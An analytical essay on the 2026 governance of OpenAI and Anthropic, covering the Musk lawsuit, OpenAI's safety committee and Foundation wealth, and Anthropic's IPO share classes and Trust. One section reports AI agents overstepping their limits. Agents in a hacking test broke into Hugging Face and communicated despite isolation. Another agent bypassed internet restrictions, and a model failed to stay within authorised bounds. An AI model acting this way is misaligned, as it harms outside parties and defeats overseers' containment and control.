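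Musk said he thought he was funding a charity but had instead given OpenAI "free funding to create a startup". OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit, that the mission had never changed, and that the nonprofit's board still ran the company. The founding certificate probably favours OpenAI on legal form, since it committed the nonprofit to charitable aims and a charity may own a business. It is less helpful on how much private individuals may earn from that business. Brockman, who sat on the nonprofit's board when it created the for-profit in 2019, has a stake worth about $30 billion, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

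The jury heard former directors describe a board that could not trust its chief executive's information and lost most of its members after dismissing him. OpenAI's side could point to the nonprofit's gains. Daniel Hemel and John Coates, who teach law at New York University and Harvard, saw no problem with the for-profit, and CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* recounts testimony that it had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit. But a rich nonprofit may still be unable to overrule its managers. Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had delayed models was more relevant to the question of who controlled OpenAI. He gave it under oath, though it also suited OpenAI's argument that the nonprofit was still in charge.

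The suit put the nonprofit's directors in an awkward position, because OpenAI was fighting a claim whose proceeds would have gone to the nonprofit. They had legitimate reasons to oppose it. Musk owned a competitor, and the evidence included texts in which he and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. An order to undo the restructuring could also have driven investors away and reduced the value of the Foundation's shares. But nearly all the directors also sat on the board of the company that might have had to pay, so it is hard to tell whether they were protecting the nonprofit or the company.

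On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued that Musk could not claim for any harm before August 2021. Musk testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had known about plans for a for-profit since 2017 and had registered a company for that purpose through his family office. The founders' emails from 2017 support OpenAI on this point.

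The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn factual findings.

Musk complained that the court had ruled only on a "calendar technicality". He was right that it never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. The dismissal left OpenAI's structure in place without a ruling on whether it was lawful, so SAN's summary, "OpenAI's structure upheld", goes too far. The dismissal also does not bind the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were not parties to the case. Investors probably did not mind that the legal question was left open.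 Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, wrote that the verdict took "a worst-case scenario off the table".

The time limit also makes it hard for any private person to enforce a charity's purpose. OpenAI moved away from its original form in several steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor may struggle to prove any harm after an early step, and may be too late to sue once the harm is obvious. A claim about the October 2025 recapitalization would still be in time, but few people besides the two attorneys general could bring one.

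### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's rules for dangerous models, which it classes as High or Critical according to how much harm they could do in fields such as cybersecurity. As Stokel-Walker describes the procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can intervene.

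Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine report that draws on TechCrunch, describes the committee's authority in stronger terms, as the final say on releases. The two accounts are compatible, because a committee that can halt any release has the final say whenever it chooses to intervene. In practice, though, it matters a great deal whether the committee must approve a model before its release or simply has the option to stop it.

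OpenAI's unpublished contract with the committee grants it "an effective approval right" and would presumably settle whether a model needs the committee's approval before release or can be released unless the committee objects. Suppose Altman approves a model on Monday for release on Thursday, and two of the committee's part-time members are travelling. If approval is required, the model has to wait for them. If the committee can only object, the model is released on Thursday unless the members find time to read the test results and act.

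The framework also fits awkwardly with the rule in OpenAI Group's charter that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain called this rule the most important concession the two states had obtained. The rule applies to directors, but the framework leaves release decisions to the chief executive or his delegate. Altman is both chief executive and a director, so he could hardly claim that the rule did not apply to him. It is less clear that it would cover a delegate who was not on the board.

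### The July attack, the pauses and the Astra models

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen to attack Hugging Face. In a report that August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

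The Safety and Security Committee could not have halted an attack the company had not noticed. But someone at OpenAI had approved the test and judged its safeguards good enough, and it is unclear who. The release procedure offers little guidance on internal tests, and California's memorandum leaves unclear whether the committee must consider them.

In August OpenAI paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, where that work did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. It also paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according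 to the Associated Press.

The press accounts attribute these pauses to OpenAI as a company, which could mean Altman, other executives, the committee or all of them together. The executives had good reasons to stop even without pressure from the Foundation, since agents that break into other people's systems expose the company to lawsuits and investigations. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up time and money for safety, but weak evidence that the Foundation could force it to if the executives refused.

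The release of Astra is more informative about the committee. On 1 September OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. Axios reported that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and that OpenAI limited the model's full abilities to a small group of testers. Under the framework, the decision to release belonged to Altman or his delegate. Since the release went ahead, the committee either approved it or chose not to halt it. The committee may have insisted on the restrictions, or the executives may have proposed them before it had to.

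Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by early September, according to Cadena 3. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for his view of the company's approach to safety. The committee could disclose whether it voted on Astra and attached conditions without helping any attacker, though it has good reason to keep the details of a security failure secret.

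At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The founders hoped the nonprofit would make this kind of decision, but it is again unclear from outside whether the committee stopped the release or the executives withdrew it.

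Ellen Aprill, the tax scholar who co-wrote the 2024 study of OpenAI's nonprofit, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. The only direct evidence that the committee has held anything back is still Kolter's testimony in Musk's failed lawsuit, which he gave in the spring, before any of these incidents. The memorandum does not require California or Delaware to tell the public how the committee voted, so more such evidence may not emerge without another lawsuit.

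### New directors and the states' deadline

The Foundation added three directors in 2026. In July it appointed David Vélez, the founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to its own board and to OpenAI Group's. Quartz (2026) connected the appointments to OpenAI's plans for a public listing. On 9 September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

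The Delaware Department of Justice's published condition gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second Foundation director, in addition to Kolter, who was not on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano's appointment met that deadline seven weeks early.

OpenAI did only what the condition required. The Foundation had eight directors at the start of 2026. If nobody else has joined or left since, it now has eleven, nine of whom also serve on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter and Christiano, the two who don't, would need four of those nine to vote with them to replace the Group's board. If Vélez and Vince had joined only the Group's board, Kolter and Christiano would have been two of nine Foundation directors instead of two of eleven. Aprill thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly to give out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many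 shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The position is better on the Safety and Security Committee. If its four members from November 2025 are all still serving, Christiano is the fifth, and he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority. Christiano also has technical knowledge that most of the other members lack. He led OpenAI's research on making AI systems pursue what people want, known as alignment, from 2017 to 2021. He also helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback.

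He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he has now served on both companies' custodian bodies. His new committee has more direct power over releases than the Trust has.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He expected the automation of AI research to take from several months to several years, and noted that OpenAI had predicted it might be possible within 18 months. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

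He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard for his own committee to meet, because outsiders could verify that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but not whether the committee played any part in the decision.

Christiano kept his job as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This largely removes the direct conflict of interest, but the government loses an expert evaluator. Cadena 3 expected the arrangement to do little to calm wider concerns about the industry's influence on policy. The committee's most technical new member also now has a second job, and critics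 such as Tyler Whitmer already thought the committee had too little time for its work.

### The mission statement, the grants and the $167 billion

In its tax filing for 2024, the nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission. The change attracted criticism, but its legal effect is probably small. The purpose in the nonprofit's charter is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it did not include the word. Still, an attorney general suing the directors for neglecting safety could have cited the older wording as their own description of the mission.

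The Foundation now also describes itself as dedicated to ensuring that "AI benefits all of humanity", without the word "general". This looser wording suits its new work as a grant-maker because it easily covers medical research with today's AI. The charter, by contrast, is about a technology that OpenAI had not yet claimed to have built when the charter was written.

For years the nonprofit gave away very little. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when most of its work moved to the for-profit, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it granted $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley for research on controlling very capable AI. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, mostly through a programme for community groups.

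In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, promised at least $1 billion in grants within a year for health research, the effects of AI on jobs, and what the Foundation calls AI resilience. By early December the Foundation had approved commitments of that size and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site relaying New York Times reporting. The Foundation has set no deadline for spending the $25 billion it pledged in October 2025, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

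Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) names Jacob Trefethen, formerly of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, as head of life sciences grants and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba as head of AI resilience. The resilience work includes making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats. OpenAI's own products may contribute to problems in all three areas. Zaremba knows those products well, but researchers who want to show that OpenAI's models are dangerous would have to ask one of its founders for money.

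On 1 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the Foundation held assets of about $167 billion, more than any other American charity. The figure comes from a tax filing and gives the value on 31 December 2025, when the Foundation had about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If those shares were 26 percent of OpenAI Group, the whole company was worth about $540 billion.

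In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a higher valuation of $852 billion. A 26 percent stake would have been worth about $220 billion at that valuation, or about $190 billion if the $852 billion included the new money and the new shares diluted the Foundation's stake.

The share rights appear to be the warrant from the recapitalization. OpenAI did not disclose the warrant's size at the time, but two months later the rights were valued at $26.8 billion. The warrant pays off only if the share price rises more than tenfold, so about a sixth of the Foundation's reported wealth depended on that growth.

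These holdings give the Foundation a large financial interest in decisions it is supposed to judge without regard to profit. At December 2025 values, delaying a model would have cost the Foundation about $14 billion if the delay had lowered OpenAI Group's share price by 10 percent. That is more than 300 times what the Foundation gave away that year. Its directors could believe in good faith that this money would have cured diseases. The charter's strict rule for safety decisions cannot easily stop people who sit on both boards from thinking about the Foundation's grants.

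Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on whether the nonprofit's wealth serves a charitable purpose. He thought whether the product serves humanity was equally important, and tax forms reveal little about that.

### The planned listing

By July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public. The coalition of California nonprofits that had petitioned the state's attorney general in 2025, now called EyesOnOpenAI, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of its structure. Two of the coalition's members, Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar, made its case in the Fortune article *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), writing that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls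 public.

They pointed out that the Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, so it could sell its whole 26 percent stake and still appoint the board. Public investors would then own a company whose directors were chosen by a charity that had no money in it and was legally obliged to put its mission before the share price. The company's charter also requires directors to ignore stockholders' interests in certain safety decisions, but does not define those decisions. They wanted the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI had explained what these arrangements could cost investors. They were particularly worried because the SEC had proposed to require less disclosure from companies with high valuations.

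The coalition wants OpenAI to serve the public, and it needs much of the same information as the investors on whose behalf it argues. A full prospectus would probably have to describe the Safety and Security Committee's powers, and perhaps include the contract that defines them. Investors warned about those powers before buying would also find it harder to complain later that the Foundation had put safety before profit, just as OpenAI's first investors would have after signing the purple box in 2019. But if the warnings lower the share price, OpenAI's executives and existing investors will have one more reason to want the Foundation's powers reduced.

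Bracy and Aguilar also reported that California's attorney general, responding to their public records request, had confirmed "an ongoing investigation into OpenAI". This is the coalition's account, and the scope of the investigation is unclear. The attorney general may suspect a breach of the memorandum, or his office may have used "investigation" to mean its continuing supervision of the company. If he did find a breach, a listing would make it harder to fix, because thousands of new stockholders would have bought shares relying on the structure he had accepted.

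OpenAI generally maintains that its structure works as intended. After the Musk verdict, its lawyer William Savitt described OpenAI as "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization" that would remain faithful to its mission. In September the Foundation said the two attorneys general had "helped strengthen the governance framework". Neither statement answers the coalition's question about how much the Foundation's powers could cost stockholders, which OpenAI would have to address in a prospectus.

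The California Attorney General's memorandum ties the Foundation's right to appoint directors to the Class N stock, so a listing would not by itself weaken that right. But a public market would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell ordinary shares and spend the proceeds. By selling, the Foundation would become less dependent on one company's share price, but it would lose votes that help protect its chosen directors from removal.

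In May many people expected OpenAI to go public in the last quarter of 2026, although analysts at PitchBook thought the listing might slip into 2027 because of OpenAI's costs and its $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments. Anthropic went public in November. In early December OpenAI was still looking for private money. It wanted $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, down from its earlier target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report based on international coverage. A private round of that size makes a listing before the end of the year unlikely.

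The same report put OpenAI's expected cash spending for 2026 at $45 billion. EconoTimes reported that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that its results for the quarter were running nearly 20 percent below its projections. The halted training and the shelved model may have contributed to the weak results, as may competition from Anthropic and both companies' price cuts. OpenAI was also preparing to release another model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, which the committee would have to judge while the company was short of its targets and asking investors for money.

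## September to December 2026: Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. To prepare for the sale, the company rewrote its charter and gave its founders far more votes than their shares would normally carry. They previously had no extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In September the company was asking stockholders to approve the change, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. Anthropic published the terms on 26 October in its S-1, the registration document a company files with the SEC before a listing.

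Dario Amodei owned about 2 percent of Anthropic, and the other six founders had similar stakes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With only ordinary shares, the seven founders could have lost any vote in which the other stockholders voted together against them, including elections for the board seats that the Trust does not fill.

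Delaware law normally requires the board to propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. Directors chosen by the Trust held four of Anthropic's seven seats by then, so if a majority of the board approved the founders' new powers, at least one of those directors must have supported them. The trustees' views are unclear. They may have welcomed founder control as a defence against investors, but they also had reason to worry about their own position.

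### The five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share, with 49.9 percent of the total between them | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, one share | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the total | None |
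| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, one share | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |

General matters are nearly everything that stockholders decide, including who fills the seats the Trust does not control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But Anthropic described its own structure in its prospectus as having no direct precedent among public companies, according to *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* (UA.News, relaying CNBC).

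Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest commercial partners out of the company's elections. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, but that neither can vote those shares on general matters. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes. Such sales don't threaten the founders' control, because all Class A shares together still have only 49.9 percent of the votes.

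Anthropic also placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, in its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The Trust's single share has no financial value, so the Trust itself loses nothing if its trustees cause a delay that lowers the share price. The OpenAI Foundation could lose billions of dollars in the same situation.

### How four founders can outvote everyone else

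Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four can therefore direct all of its 50.1 percent, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Suppose four founders oppose a merger that every other holder of Class A stock supports, including the three remaining founders. The four can defeat the merger by casting the Class F share against it, even without the votes of their own Class A shares.

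After the offering, the seven founders together have about 61.3 percent of the vote when they agree. This consists of 50.1 percent plus about 11.2 percent from their personal Class A shares. Each founder's Class A shares carry about 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to *Anthropic IPO*, a Financial Express article on insiders' holdings.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, three founders might support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstain. If 60 percent of the Class A votes are in favour, 60 percent of the Class F votes are too, and the proposal passes. Public stockholders can therefore decide a matter when the founders are divided, though the founders also vote the Class A stock they own, about 22 percent of the total.

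Selling new shares does not reduce Class F's percentage. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in the class's vote. This may matter in practice, because each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Keeping that pledge would leave each with about $4 billion of stock at the offer price, if they sold nothing more, which is still a strong personal interest in Anthropic's success.

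### The Trust's fourth seat

News reports differ on how many directors the Trust can choose. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on a September draft of the filing, says the Trust can choose four of the seven. In November, an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News reported that the Trust elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth, whom it can appoint or remove only with the consent of the board's nominating committee.

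These accounts are compatible, because the Trust has four seats but needs the committee's approval for one of them. Zinner describes the final prospectus the same way. His article credits a bot as co-author, so it warrants some caution, but his description agrees with the Associated Press report, and Zvi also found in the S-1 that one of the Trust's seats was "trickier" than the others.

The condition matters because dismissing the chief executive takes four of seven votes. Suppose the trustees conclude that Amodei has released a dangerous model, but none of the directors will act against him. The trustees can replace three of the directors they chose. If the committee protects the fourth, that director and the three elected by the other stockholders can keep Amodei by four votes to three. If the fourth seat is vacant, the committee can reject the Trust's candidates and leave the board divided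 three to three. A motion normally fails on a tie, so Amodei would stay.

This makes the fourth director unusually secure. The founders cannot vote the director out through Class F, and the Trust cannot remove the director without the committee. An independent-minded director could therefore resist both the founders and the Trust, but the Trust can depend on a majority only while the fourth director agrees with it. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" if they disagree with the board.

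The Associated Press expected the founders to control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, has a seat on it, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of its board. The Trust's power therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that can limit that power. Anthropic used the exemption only for this committee, and its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to the Financial Express.

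Unless the charter prevents it, four Trust-elected directors could presumably get around this obstacle by replacing the committee's members, since a board normally appoints its own committees. But they would need the fourth director's vote, and the trustees would probably be seeking the committee's consent only because they had lost that director's support.

The directors also have more money at stake than the trustees. Reed Hastings holds 9,410 Anthropic shares as restricted stock units, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering. Financial Express also lists a proposed $3 million purchase for Chris Liddell, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee. Neither sum is large for a wealthy executive, and the charitable fund would not make Hastings richer. Still, the Trust acts through directors who may have a financial interest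 in Anthropic, even though it keeps its own members free of one.

### Who can now overrule the Trust

From 2023, large majorities of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The listing gave much of that power to the founders. Zvi concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The employees vote through Class E. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as voting on specified protections, and Zvi found that its votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged 10,000 shares would have about ten times the votes of one who has pledged 1,000. This seems intended to give the people most willing to give up their money the most say over the company's safeguards.

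It is unclear how large a majority the founders and employees need. If Anthropic kept the earlier route that required 85 percent of all votes, and counted Class F and Class A together, the founders would have 61.3 percent and need another 23.7 percentage points, or about three-fifths of everyone else's votes. If Class E votes count separately, the founders may not need any votes from public investors.

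The old rules also gave dissenting founders more protection. The route that counted each group of stockholders separately had come to require about six of the seven founders. If the founders now vote through the Class F share, four are enough. The separate Series A vote also seems to have disappeared, since all five classes are common stock and none belongs to the Series A investors. If so, early investors such as Jaan Tallinn can no longer block a change as a group.

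Employees are a plausible replacement, though a less independent one because they work for the founders. Those with many Class E votes have made costly pledges, and many of them know the technology well. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023 to get their chief executive back, whereas Anthropic's could support their founders by voting. If Class E's consent is essential, they could also check the founders by refusing it.

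The Trust is now better protected against outsiders. Under the earlier rules, founders who sold enough of their stock could have lost the ability to block an override. Now an investor could buy every Class A share, including the founders', and still have only 49.9 percent of the general vote, so a hostile investor cannot easily remove the trustees unless some founders cooperate.

A charter amendment would probably also need the board's approval. Under Delaware's default rule, four of seven directors can propose one, so the three directors elected by Class F and Class A could do so with the support of the Trust's fourth director. The fourth seat therefore matters for the Trust's survival as well as for the choice of chief executive.

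Anthropic earlier required 75 percent of its directors to approve changes that harm the Trust. If the new charter kept that rule, six of the seven directors would have to agree, so two of the Trust's directors could block an amendment by voting against it. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, considers the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen. Stokel-Walker, who interviewed him, reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties.

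The founders would also gain more from abolishing the Trust now. Class F votes on every director the Trust does not choose, so if the Trust lost its power and its seats passed to the general vote, Founder LLC could elect the whole board. Under the older arrangement, the founders would have had to share those seats with investors, who might later have used them against the founders. That risk gave them a selfish reason to keep the Trust, and that reason is now much weaker.

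### The end of Class F, and a change in Class T

Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg. The Straits Times reports that a founder can lose membership by leaving the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". The September draft also counted founders' successors. If the final terms do the same, Class F could outlast the founders' careers.

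Class E expires at the same time as Class F. Class A stockholders would then control the general vote, and founders and employees could no longer use those two classes to overrule the Trust. Zvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point, which he thinks should come long after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right, the Trust will have its greatest freedom only after the period when its designers most wanted it to be independent.

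The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL, so only one group would face election each year. Investors elect at most three of the seven directors. If those three were in different groups, a hostile investor would need three annual elections to replace them all, and would still not have a majority.

A staggered board protects poor directors as well as good ones. If the Trust's appointees also served three-year terms, the trustees could be stuck with a bad choice unless they kept their right to remove directors between elections. Many large American companies have given up staggered boards so that stockholders can respond more quickly to bad management.

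Class T has no expiry date, and the Trust cannot sell it. But Anthropic has planned for the stock to end or pass to someone else, saying it wants "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A new holder might not have the Trust's obligation to serve the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

That duty is a weak safeguard, since Anthropic did not think it was enough without the Trust. If Class T passed to a holder who cared mainly about profit, that holder could choose directors who gave profit as much weight as the law allowed.

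### Who can sue after the listing

The listing greatly reduces the investment needed to sue over Anthropic's public benefit duty. The Delaware Code usually requires stockholders who sue to own at least 2 percent of the company's shares, but in a listed company they need only $2 million worth if that is less.

| | At a valuation of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|
| 2 percent of the company | $30 billion |
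| Alternative for a listed company | $2 million |
| Shares needed for $2 million at $83 each | About 24,100 |

The new threshold is 15,000 times lower. The $1.5 trillion valuation includes employees' options and similar rights, so 2 percent of the shares actually outstanding would be worth about $22 billion, still about 11,000 times the new threshold. A group of 2,000 people could qualify if each bought $1,000 of stock. Members of the public still have no right to sue just because a dangerous model threatens them, but they can now gain that right by becoming investors.

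Meeting the threshold to sue does not guarantee a useful remedy for investors who care about the mission, because the directors keep their wide discretion. Investors who care only about profit can meet the same threshold, and might sue over a model they think Anthropic delayed for too long. The Trust gains nothing from the change because its one share has no market value, so it would still have to act by replacing directors.

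Gadinis expects the flow of information to be as powerful a check as the special share classes. Listed companies have to report their finances, investors ask questions, and managers who mislead them can face lawsuits. Disclosure was useful even before the first trade. Anthropic stated in the S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. Frazier had seen no explicit rule requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If Anthropic has no such rule, the Trust may learn of a bad release only after the fact, when replacing directors could no longer prevent it.

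### The listing and the money it raised

Anthropic had hoped to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. Strong demand let it charge $83 and increase the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Anthropic reserved up to 20 percent for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion and was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June.

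The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed just above $97, a gain of 17 percent on the offer price (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell to $88.91 the next day. Investors evidently did not consider the limits on their votes a serious obstacle, but the high price is not evidence of whether those limits serve the public.

In a private sale at the same time, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of stock, all of it Class N. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy. Some of the money replaced financing promised earlier. Google's $10 billion purchase, for example, reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from Google by the same amount.

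Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With the new money, it has more than three times the $70.7 billion it must pay under its contracts over the following twelve months. For the next year or so, investors will probably struggle to force a change in Anthropic's structure by withholding capital, as OpenAI's investors tried to in 2024.

The contracts create a different kind of pressure, because Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The company could afford to delay one model for a few months, but a long pause would make it much harder to pay for the computers it has ordered. Some suppliers also have contractual rights if Anthropic does not pay its rent or if equipment deliveries fall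 behind. Zinner found no proof that suppliers have used these rights to influence the company, but Class N shares limit only a supplier's votes, not its influence as a creditor.

Most existing holders agreed not to sell their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to a year. Each founder had already sold almost 3.4 million shares, worth about $280 million, in the offering. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, around 10 December. Funds that track the index would then have to buy the stock even if their managers disliked its voting structure.

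### Protecting the mission from investors, or from the founders

The argument for founder control is strongest when the threat comes from investors. The Trust's right to elect directors does not stop stockholders from voting on a merger or from filling the other three seats. Class F gives the founders a majority on those matters and makes a hostile takeover much harder. It also spreads power among seven people, whereas Elon Musk kept most of it at SpaceX.

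Anthropic can also point to times when its leaders gave up revenue. In its filing, it cited its decision not to build image and video generators, and it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Both choices deserve some credit, but the company said it left out image and video partly to save computing power for research and safety, which could also be a sensible way to compete. The restrictions on Mythos Preview are better evidence because Anthropic limited a product it had already built.

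On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to train and release models only as fast as safety allowed, and not to bend to "either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Class F helps him keep that promise if stockholders object. However, Zvi read the S-1 as showing that Anthropic will not slow the frontier of AI on its own. He also found that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its competitors if that plan fails. So even without pressure from stockholders, the founders could believe that moving quickly is good for both the mission and the business.

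In that situation, founder control protects the people whom the Trust is supposed to check. All seven founders were still working at Anthropic when it filed. They have stayed together for more than five years, and two of them are brother and sister, which makes it less likely that one would break with the others over a risky model. Because the founders usually agree, requiring four of their seven votes restrains them only weakly.

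According to public accounts of the filing, the founders need the employees' support to overrule the Trust, and they cannot replace the three directors it controls outright. Trustees who choose those directors well can ensure that someone on the board asks difficult questions, but three directors cannot stop a release or dismiss Dario Amodei. The Trust needs the fourth director's support to do either. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees would need the consent of a committee that includes Daniela Amodei to replace that director.

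Class F gives Anthropic more protection from its investors but weakens the Trust against the founders. That seems a poor trade for the public, because investors already had limited power over a board that the Trust had mostly chosen. The founders make the daily decisions about what to build and release, so their mistakes are the ones the trustees are most likely to have to correct. If the founders and the Trust block each other, the founders have an advantage because they already run the company.

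## Who chooses the custodians, and whom they answer to

In 2016 Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". OpenAI never held such an election. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit choose one another, as do the trustees who share control of Anthropic with its founders. The table lists the best-documented members of both bodies.

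| Body | Member | Served | Nationality or base | Field | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 2015–2023, since 2024 | US | Start-ups | Founders, later the new board |
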